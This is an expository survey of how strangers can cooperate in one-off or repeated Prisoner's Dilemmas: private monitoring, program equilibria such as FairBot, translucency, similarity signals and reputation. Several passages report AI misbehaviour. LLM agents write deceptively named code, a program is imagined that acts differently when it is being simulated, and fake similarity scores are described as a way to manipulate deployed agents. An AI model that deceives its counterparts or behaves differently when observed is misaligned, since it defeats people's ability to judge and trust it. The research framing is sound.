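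Letting players talk seems to be a sounder remedy. In some equilibria, the players regularly report what they have observed, and nobody gains by lying because a player's report doesn't affect her own payoff. Heller argues that these equilibria survive invasions that destroy the belief-free ones. With such talk, the result in Sugaya's (2012) *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* requires only a condition on how well the signals reveal each individual player's moves. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, prove that a folk theorem also holds when players can pay to see the others' current moves accurately, however much this costs.

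### Judging by one's own rewards

These constructions assume that the players know how likely each signal is after each move. A learning agent in a complicated environment seldom knows this and may not even know which actions count as defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed a rule that uses only the agent's own rewards. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold and defects otherwise.

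To apply the rule, the researchers train two policies by reinforcement learning. One maximises the agent's own reward and serves as defection, while the other maximises the sum of both players' rewards and serves as cooperation. The threshold lies between the agent's payoff when both players cooperate and its payoff when it cooperates with a defector. If those payoffs are 3 and 0 and the leniency is 5 per cent, the threshold is 2.85.

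Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run results for games in which the average reward does not depend on the starting position:

- If the partner cooperates, both players end up with the payoff from mutual cooperation.
- If the partner pushes the agent's average below the threshold, the partner earns no more than the payoff from mutual defection.

The second result still lets Bob gain by defecting occasionally. If he defects in just under 5 per cent of rounds, Alice's average stays a little above 2.85, so she keeps cooperating. He averages almost 3.1, which is more than he would get by always cooperating. He can defect in the same share of rounds in a longer match because Alice's leniency is fixed, whereas a review margin shrinks as the match gets longer.

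In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma the rule is otherwise very secure. If Alice opens by cooperating and can see her exact payoffs, her total never falls more than 1 point below what she could guarantee. This security doesn't carry over to every game. The defecting policy is one half of an equilibrium, so it protects the agent from a self-interested partner, but perhaps not from one who wants to do damage. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that their rule gives no general guarantee against adversaries.

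"Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information" (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposes a rule by which an agent decides whether to cooperate based on its own past rewards. The paper tests the rule in Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Catching a young fish is worth 1 point. If an agent leaves the young fish alone, they swim across, mature and are worth 3 points each to the other agent. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and with copies of themselves, and soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

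The second test was a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the best joint result is for nobody to score. In a riskier version, the other player loses 20 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, which gives the same average loss. The baseline was approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which observes each of its partner's actions and estimates how much the partner stood to gain from it.

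| | Score with a copy | Loss to a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong, reward rule | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary Pong, approximate tit-for-tat | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, reward rule | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong, approximate tit-for-tat | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky version the reward rule fails, and its partner does better by defecting. The games lasted 1,000 time steps, which was too short for luck to average out. After a defector scores nine times, there is a 39 per cent chance that the agent has not lost any points. Approximate tit-for-tat remained fairly safe but did worse when paired with a copy of itself, and it can't be used where actions are hidden, as in Fishery. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to judge both intentions and results.

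Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) shows that, for two players with private records, the folk theorem holds in almost all cases if each player can receive enough different signals. The players need neither communication nor a shared random device, but this is again a result about equilibrium.

Sugaya and Wolitzky found that patient players gain surprisingly little when a trusted mediator collects the signals and keeps them from the players, which makes long reviews possible. In games with finitely many moves, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lost payoff shrinks roughly with the square root of 1 − δ, whether or not the players see the signals. A match with an expected length of 10,000 rounds therefore loses about a tenth as much per round as one of 100 rounds. Pooling the signals makes the evidence more precise, but it also requires larger punishments,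 which are harder to carry out by transferring payoffs between players instead of destroying them.

This holds only when the signals help to show who defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that in earlier models where the signal, like the alarm, could not identify the culprit, patient players could reach full efficiency only if they did not learn how their reviews were going.

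## Does reading each other's code make both possible in one encounter?

Suppose Alice and Bob will meet only once, and each writes a program to choose their move. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns either "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Both players finish their programs before either program runs, so each program can respond to the other.

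### Cooperating with an identical program

According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), four works from 1984 to 2004, by McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz, describe the same solution, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Binmore also considered players who exchange complete descriptions of themselves as machines, but he thought that even they would be irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

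The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. If Alice and Bob both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to change.

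The program is also secure. It cooperates only with a program whose text is identical, which cooperates in return, so its user never gets the sucker's payoff. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if no other program can defect while it cooperates, and names this one CliqueBot. Its user is never outscored and no opponent gets more than 3, so it achieves in one encounter what friendly rivals achieve only in an endless match. The only difference from the anonymous encounter is that Alice's move can now depend on Bob's program.

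### Which outcomes can be equilibria

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. Players can reach a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if they could produce it by choosing their moves independently and it gives each player at least their threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. With two players, the threat point equals the security value.

In the proof, everyone submits the same program, which contains each player's part in the agreement and a punishment for each player. If the text of Bob's program differs from Alice's, her program holds him to his threat point. This result applies to a single encounter, whereas the folk theorem for repeated games requires patient players.

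The theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, and so are programs that carry out the lopsided arrangement described for repeated play, which gives Alice 1.2 and Bob 4.2. Reading each other's code doesn't settle which equilibrium the players should choose, which is a bargaining problem.

Punishment can also hurt the punisher. In Chicken, with S at 1 and P at 0, a program that cooperates with its copy and defects against everything else gets 0 against a program that always defects, although its user could have guaranteed herself 1 by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting both punishes Bob and protects Alice, which is why CliqueBot has no security loss there.

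### Proving that the other program will cooperate

CliqueBot compares texts, so if Bob renames one variable, two programs that would behave identically defect against each other. Alice could add a list of acceptable programs, but she would have to think of them all beforehand.

She would do better to look at what Bob's program does. Her program could run his and copy its move, but if his does the same, each program keeps running the other and neither finishes.

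Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if there is one. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves nothing false, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when the other program will too.

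It is less obvious what two FairBots do. If both find proofs, both cooperate, and if neither does, both defect. Either outcome looks consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, decides between them. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate".
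2. Suppose it has a proof. Then each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate.
3. Step 2 follows directly from the two programs' code, so Peano Arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
5. Both find this proof, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The argument still works if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages, and even if they use somewhat different formal systems.

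FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They compare it to cooperating with a cold virus because it has "chosen" not to mutate into something worse, which nobody feels obliged to do. Someone who cares about the other player's payoff may disagree, but that concern would change the payoffs and therefore the game.

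A second design, PrudentBot, adds a test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot, and it is unexploitable.

The second test needs a stronger set of axioms. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires showing that there is no proof that the defector cooperates. That depends on Peano Arithmetic being consistent. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an axiom for this test. Barasz and colleagues also show that designs of this kind need some test involving a third program. FairBot and the unconditional cooperator both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so PrudentBot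 couldn't tell them apart by looking only at how they act toward it.

### Limiting the search

These agents are logical formulas that may search through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to stop. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a FairBot that gives up after checking every proof up to length *k*. If *k* is too small, two copies defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the copies cooperate once *k* is large enough, rather than each searching in vain until it reaches the limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check that programs can cooperate on the basis of Löb's theorem.

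Small changes to the rule can reverse the outcome. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare two programs with limited proof searches. DUPOC, which is the limited FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate, but two copies of CUPOD defect, even though CUPOD cooperates by default. The CUPOD result follows from the same kind of argument as FairBot's, with "both defect" as the statement to be proved.

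CUPOD is also less secure than DUPOC. Bob can write a program that defects only after a calculation too long for any proof within CUPOD's limit to cover, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. DUPOC defects against any program it can't analyse, so it may miss a chance to cooperate, but its user never gets less than 1.

### Running the other program

Proofs are slow to find, and when the other program is something like a large neural network, there may be no practical way to prove anything about its output. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to simulation and avoids endless simulation by having the program sometimes stop at random. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

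Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε at 0.1. One time in ten, Alice's program cooperates at once. Otherwise it runs Bob's program, which cooperates at once one time in ten and otherwise runs Alice's, and so on. The chain ends with probability 1 and involves ten program runs on average, including the first. About one chain in 200 reaches 50 simulations. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the first, so both players cooperate every time and each get 3.

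Against a constant defector, Alice's program cooperates only when it stops at once, so her security loss is ε(P − S), or 0.1. No opponent can make her lose more. In an anonymous encounter, a player who accepted the same loss averaged only 1.29 against a copy of herself.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat because it "starts" by cooperating and then copies. Here ε takes the place of 1 − δ, so Bob has no reason to cheat if ε is at most 1/3, just as he had none against tit-for-tat if δ was at least 2/3.

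Alice can make her loss as small as she likes by reducing ε, but the average number of runs is 1/ε, so a loss of 0.001 takes a thousand runs on average. She only needs more computing time to become more secure here, whereas in the anonymous encounter she had to give up cooperation.

This assumes that Bob's program can't tell a simulation from the real encounter. If it could, it would cooperate when Alice's program simulated it and defect in the real encounter.

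### More than two players

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to larger groups. With three players, each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the simulations may never end. When ε is 0.1, they end with probability only 1/9.

Their own program draws a random number that sets how many levels of simulation it runs. It then simulates the other programs, controlling the random numbers they receive so that each runs fewer levels. The simulation therefore always ends, and the program can look at a whole simulated history instead of a single move. The number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of levels, but many are duplicates, so a program that stores its results finishes in a reasonable time.

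If all the programs can read the same random numbers, Cooper and colleagues obtain a full folk theorem: the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their threat point. If each program has only its own random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. Their example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing.
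- If two hire lawyers, everybody gets 9, whatever the third does. A single lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose one pirate's program defects three times in four. Each of the other two programs detects defection at most three times in four, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most nine times in sixteen. The defector then averages 10.75, which is more than 10. He also gets more than 10 if the others punish him by defecting too. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program of this general type can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers. Although the pirates can read each other's code, the two who have to punish can't coordinate.

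### When two sound designs meet

All of these programs cooperate with their copies and are secure or nearly secure, but Alice and Bob may choose different ones. The table shows what each program on the left earns for its user against each opponent, with ε = 0.1.

| | Its copy | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
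| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Simulating program | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 |

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other, although they work differently. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, whether it cooperates without simulating or copies FairBot's move. FairBot can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the simulating program cooperates. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines this kind of pairing.

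PrudentBot and the simulating program fail to cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would defect against a constant defector. The simulating program cooperates with a constant defector one time in ten, so no such proof exists and PrudentBot defects. The simulating program then copies the defection nine times in ten. Alice could rewrite PrudentBot to accept programs that defect against constant defectors at least 90 per cent of the time, but she would have to anticipate Bob's design. Designers can avoid such failures by agreeing on standards in advance, but then the programs no longer meet quite as strangers.

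No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent that can read its code can reward or punish any feature of it, sensible or not. For any program, someone can write another that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector, and so defects against unexploitable programs.

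A slight difference in what a program checks can also make it exploitable. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. It behaves exactly as FairBot does against every program that decides by the same kind of proofs. But if Alice uses JustBot, Bob can write a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text. JustBot cooperates with Bob's program, which defects, and Alice gets 0.

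### Programs written by language models

Until recently, theorists wrote nearly all the programs for these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models can read and write such programs, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

For the reading test, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84 per cent when they also replaced the other names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that use chance. The task is easier than FairBot's because a constant cooperator doesn't react to its opponent, so the model never has to analyse a program that is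 also analysing it.

In the writing test, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds, saw the other's program and the results, and rewrote their own, ten times over. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and some to deceive when it helped. Agents of all three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which the other two types moderately exploited.

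The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first of the ten stages and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. They still adapted to each other, since a model acting as judge found no link between an agent's program and the opponent's previous one in only 9.9 per cent of cases. But reacting to moves over ten rounds was easier than parsing code, so these results are weak evidence about single encounters.

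Some agents also wrote misleading code. In a second game, about collecting coins, one agent planned to hide a procedure that predicted the opponent's next move behind a naive-looking decoy function. The program it submitted left out the decoy but used bland names such as "score_after" and had no comments about prediction. Such names might mislead a hurried reader but would not affect a proof or a simulation.

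Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated evolution among the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

In a separate experiment, another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs intended to cooperate with similar programs, without requiring identical text. Pairs of independently written programs played 20 rounds, ten times over. They cooperated on 85.5 per cent of moves, and on 305 of the 306 occasions that followed mutual cooperation. This is a clear improvement on CliqueBot, which would have defected throughout. But these programs played only each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hostile program could exploit them. The instructions suggested counting how often "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appear in the opponent's code, and an opponent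 could easily fake those counts. They also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, which may explain some of the cooperation.

### The code that runs

Every guarantee here assumes that Alice's program reads the same code that Bob's side runs. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setting. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

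Suppose Bob shows Alice a FairBot but runs a program that always defects. Her program finds a valid proof about a program Bob isn't running, so it cooperates and gets 0. If Bob makes this switch with probability *s*, Alice loses *s*(P − S) on average, so her loss grows with *s* in the same way as it grew with her probability of cooperating in an anonymous encounter.

In Tennenholtz's setting, a single computer receives both programs and runs them, which prevents either player from switching programs as long as both trust the computer. But he notes that this computer isn't necessarily the authority that carries out the moves, so somebody must still make sure that Bob makes the move his program outputs. Alice also needs to know that Bob can't give his program instructions while it runs. If he can, she could read its real code and still not know what it will do.

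## How much does partial or unreliable transparency achieve?

Alice can seldom read Bob's code, but she may have some evidence about him. His manner may reveal his intentions, or somebody may have tested his software. Suppose they meet once, each is either a reciprocator or an impostor, and each gets a signal about the other's type before choosing. A reciprocator cooperates if the signal indicates that the other is a reciprocator, and defects otherwise. An impostor always defects but tries to pass as a reciprocator.

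### Two ways for a test to fail

Let *a* be the probability that a reciprocator passes and *b* the highest probability with which any impostor can pass. When *a* is low, Alice often turns away reciprocators, and when *b* is high, an impostor can often get her to cooperate.

As before, two reciprocators with independent signals average 1 + 3*a* − *a*² each, or 2.89 when *a* is 0.9. Against an impostor, Alice cooperates with probability *b*, so her security loss is at most *b*(P − S). The impostor averages 1 + 4*b*. If nearly everybody is a reciprocator and *a* is 0.9, an impostor does worse than a reciprocator when *b* is below about 0.47.

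So a rather poor test can make faking unprofitable, but it won't make Alice secure. If *b* is 0.4, impostors earn 2.6, less than the reciprocators' 2.89, but she still loses 0.4 on average to each impostor she meets.

Alice can limit her loss by cooperating only some of the time after a pass. If she will accept a loss of at most epsilon, and epsilon is below *b*, she can cooperate with probability epsilon/*b* after a pass. She then cooperates with her copy with probability epsilon × *a*/*b*. Without a signal that probability would be epsilon, so the signal multiplies it by *a*/*b*. The table assumes *a* is 0.9.

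| Chance that an impostor passes | Average with a copy, loss of at most 0.01 | Average with a copy, loss of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| 0.01 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| 0 | 2.89 | 2.90 |

In the first row the signal is useless, so the result is the same as in an anonymous encounter. The last row comes close to what programs achieve by reading each other's code, and falls short of 3 only because honest partners sometimes fail the test. The terms improve gradually in between, except for a player who requires exact security. That player will accept no loss, and so has to defect every time if *b* is above zero at all.

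Two mediocre tests can be better than one. If Alice requires Bob to pass two independent tests, each with *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.1, honest partners pass both with probability 0.81 and impostors with probability 0.01. She averages 2.77 with her copy and risks only 0.01. A single test would give her 1.26 for the same risk. But an impostor who has learned to fool one test can probably fool the other too, in which case the second test adds little.

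### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Once Alice has seen Bob's signal, she would earn more by defecting, whatever it indicates. The scheme therefore works only for players who cooperate after a pass and whose signals reveal that they will. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to be such a person. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) summarises his claim as being that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing whatever maximises one's own utility. Gauthier calls people with this disposition constrained maximisers and those without it straightforward maximisers. He assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

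His condition depends on how common each type is. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and a straightforward maximiser succeeds in exploiting one with probability *q*. In all other cases both players defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained maximiser averages 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* and a straightforward one averages 1 + 4*rq*. The constrained maximiser does better if

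*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

For constrained maximisers to do well when they make up half the population, recognition has to be 2.5 times as likely as exploitation. The ratio rises to 6.5 if they make up a tenth and to 51.5 if they make up a hundredth. Constrained maximisers can do well once they are common, but the first few would need to be excellent at telling who else is constrained.

One objection to Gauthier's argument is that even if it pays to have a disposition, acting on it may still be irrational. When Alice has to act, defecting gives her more, so Gauthier may have shown only that it can pay to become somebody who acts irrationally. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, repairs the model by allowing for accidental exploitation and discussing what values the translucency parameters can take. He still finds the argument defective as an account of strategic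 choice, because it can be said to apply only to a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, Alice can't treat *r* as given. According to Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, leading game theorists have also disputed that the Prisoner's Dilemma is suitable for thinking about moral theory.

Two constrained maximisers face the same circularity as two FairBots, since each cooperates only if the other would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Danielson wrote a program that approximates constrained maximisation and cooperates with its copy. The program seems never to earn less than P, although it can't be coherently paired with some opponents.

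### Being seen

Gauthier's argument requires that Alice can read others' dispositions, which protects her from cheats, and that others can read hers, which gives her a reason not to cheat.

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a person who would feel guilty about cheating, and can't hide it, makes an attractive partner. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) describes this as a commitment advantage, in which preferences that seem to lose their owner money end up helping her because others treat her better.

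If reading people takes effort, some cheats will survive. Suppose looking closely at someone lowers the looker's payoff by 0.25 and always reveals whether the other person is a cheat. When cheats make up less than a quarter of the population, cooperators do better not to look, and cheats prosper. Above a quarter, looking becomes worthwhile and cheats do badly. The share of cheats therefore stays near a quarter, even though looking always identifies them.

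*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) uses the idea to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games. Its player intends to cooperate and believes that if she switches to defecting, the other player may notice and defect too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if she is sure the other player intends to cooperate, she should cooperate when she thinks her switch would be noticed at least 50% of the time. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other player intends to cooperate, she should cooperate when she thinks her switch would be noticed at least 75% of the time. If she thinks that chance is below one third, she should defect even if her switch would certainly be noticed.

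This predicts that people will cooperate more when cooperating costs less or gives the other player more, and experiments support this. Players who meet anonymously through computers can't see each other's faces, but Capraro and Halpern, like Binmore, think people carry over beliefs from everyday life. They point to evidence that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous.

In this account, whether Alice cooperates depends on her beliefs, which needn't be true. If they lead her to cooperate and Bob defects, she gets 0. Such beliefs also don't ensure that anyone cooperates. A later version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (2016), notes that every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is still an equilibrium among translucent players. One player steadily exploiting the other is not an equilibrium, because the exploited player has nothing to lose by being seen to defect.

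### Similarity as the signal

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* replaces the judgement of character with a single number that measures how different the two players' policies are. Alice and Bob each submit a policy, and each policy receives this number, with noise added, before it chooses a move. Submitting a policy is an ordinary strategic choice, so the model avoids the dispute over dispositions and acts.

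In one example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, so the possible payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the difference they perceive is no greater than that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If Bob lowers his to 3/4, he cooperates half the time and Alice cooperates three quarters of the time. On average, he gains 0.5 from his own defections and loses 0.75 from hers, so the change leaves him worse off.

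But Alice isn't secure. If Bob sets his threshold at 1/2, he always defects against her, yet he is similar enough that she cooperates half the time. She averages 0.5, less than the 1 she could have guaranteed herself, and he averages 2.5. He would have earned 3 by matching her, so only a spiteful or careless Bob would do this. In general, a threshold of θ between 0 and 1 gives Alice an average of 1 + 2θ with her copy and guarantees her 1 − θ/2. Cooperating with probability θ in an anonymous game would give her the same average with her copy but guarantee only 1 − θ. The signal therefore halves the guaranteed payoff she gives up to cooperate with her copy, as would any test with *a*/*b* equal to 2.

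Any outcome that gives each player at least their security value, even a lopsided one, is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. This holds even if the measure has only two possible values, "same" and "different".

A second theorem limits these in symmetric games where each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff. It assumes that the measure treats both players alike, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does, and that a high reading reveals little about the other player's policy. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. The theorem covers the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but not the one with 5, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

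The same paper tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. It used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives −5. Two networks took turns learning to respond to each other. When they started from random settings, they reached mutual defection or came close to it in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. The networks ended up partly cooperating in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

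The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. A random opponent is also a poor substitute for a cheat, since it isn't trying to exploit anyone. The researchers suspect that their method can produce networks that cooperate with policies too different from their own.

### Language models and similarity scores

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave language models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the nine models always defected at 0, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was highest, at 70 per cent, when the score was 80, but it never cooperated at 100.

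The researchers also propose an equilibrium to describe this behaviour, in which a player considering a change of strategy assumes the other will make the same change with probability equal to the score. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind once the score is above one half, so most of the models were more cautious than the theory requires.

The models were much less cautious about where the score came from. The researchers told five of them that the score came from one of ten tests, two of which only compared random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated those two as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100. For the other models that respond to the score, *b* is close to 1 for an impostor who can show them a high score. Kundu and colleagues warn that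 people could use invented scores to manipulate deployed agents.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam, the models often gave different answers, but they cooperated more when they judged their similarity for themselves. When the researchers computed the similarity score from how often the answers agreed, the models nearly always defected. Their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and rated the similarity itself, the ratings were high and the average rose to 1.62. That is better for the players, but they were cooperating because of a similarity that their answers didn't show.

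### When deception improves too

Any test that rewards those who pass gives impostors a reason to study it, which was Binmore's objection to relying on people's expressions. The economist Arthur Robson's "secret handshake", from *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), is a costless signal that has the same problem in some games. In a population stuck hunting hare in the Stag Hunt, newcomers who give the signal, hunt stag with anybody who returns it, and hunt hare with everybody else will spread, for the same reason as the newcomers who could see each other's preferences in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model. With the payoffs Roman and colleagues used, a mimic who gives the signal and then hunts hare gets 3/4, less than the 1 he would get by hunting stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the handshake also lets cooperators spread among defectors, but a mimic who gives the signal and then defects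 gets 5 rather than the 3 he would get by cooperating, so mimics can spread in turn and make the signal worthless.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, each member of a large population has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty, but they give a player some chance of deceiving anyone at a lower level. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If neither player is deceived, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

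They define the effective cost of deception as the lowest ratio, across all levels above the bottom one, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving somebody at the bottom level. In a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is stable if and only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no greater than this cost. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the gain is 2, so for cooperation to be stable, a skill that deceives people one time in ten must cost at least 0.2 per encounter. If the effective cost is lower than the gain, nothing is stable, because newcomers who recognise and cooperate with each other can invade a population of defectors. In the stable cooperative population, everybody is at the bottom level and would be easy to fool, but fooling them costs at least as much as it earns. That doesn't protect them against a deceiver who doesn't care about the cost.

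This condition is much stricter than the earlier one, under which faking could be effortless as long as it worked less than about 47 per cent of the time. The earlier impostor defects against everybody, so he loses the cooperation of everyone who sees through him. Heller and Mohlin's deceiver knows whether the deception has worked, so he can defect when it has and cooperate when it hasn't. If he succeeds with probability *b*, he averages 3 + 2*b* before any deduction for the effort of deceiving, which beats honest cooperation however small *b* is. Alice is therefore better off if Bob can't find out the result of her test before he moves.

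## Can reputation take the place of a shared history?

Alice may never meet Bob twice, but other people have met him and remember how he treated them. If Alice can learn what they know, she can respond to his past behaviour as tit-for-tat would, using their experience instead of her own. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

Researchers usually study reputation with a simpler game. In each round, two strangers meet at random and one of them is the donor. The donor can either pay a cost *c* to give the other player, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*, or do nothing. If two players each get one turn as donor to the other, they are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = *b*, R = *b* − *c*, P = 0 and S = −*c*. A player who never gives can't end up below 0, so 0 is the security value. Alice falls short of it by *c* each time she helps somebody who never helps anyone.

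### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every player a public score. It starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. Each player has a threshold *k* and helps anyone whose score is at least *k*. In one simulation, helping gave the recipient *b* = 1 and took *c* = 0.1 from the helper. Each generation, 100 players went through 125 random pairings, and those who earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations everybody used a threshold of 0, so they helped anyone who had not refused more often than they had helped.

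The players need to know enough about each other. If Alice refuses to help, she saves *c* now, but the next time she is the recipient she loses *b* if the donor knows what she did. If donors know with probability *q*, refusing leaves her worse off on average when *qb* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*b*. Nowak and Sigmund derive this condition from a version of the model in which a player's image depends only on their last action.

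Alice can still be exploited when the condition is met. In that version she helps anyone whose record she doesn't know, so she loses (1 − *q*)*c* on average when she meets a constant defector. If *b* is five times *c*, knowing 30 per cent of people's records is enough to make helping worthwhile, but she still helps seven out of ten constant defectors. Imperfect tests of character had the same limitation.

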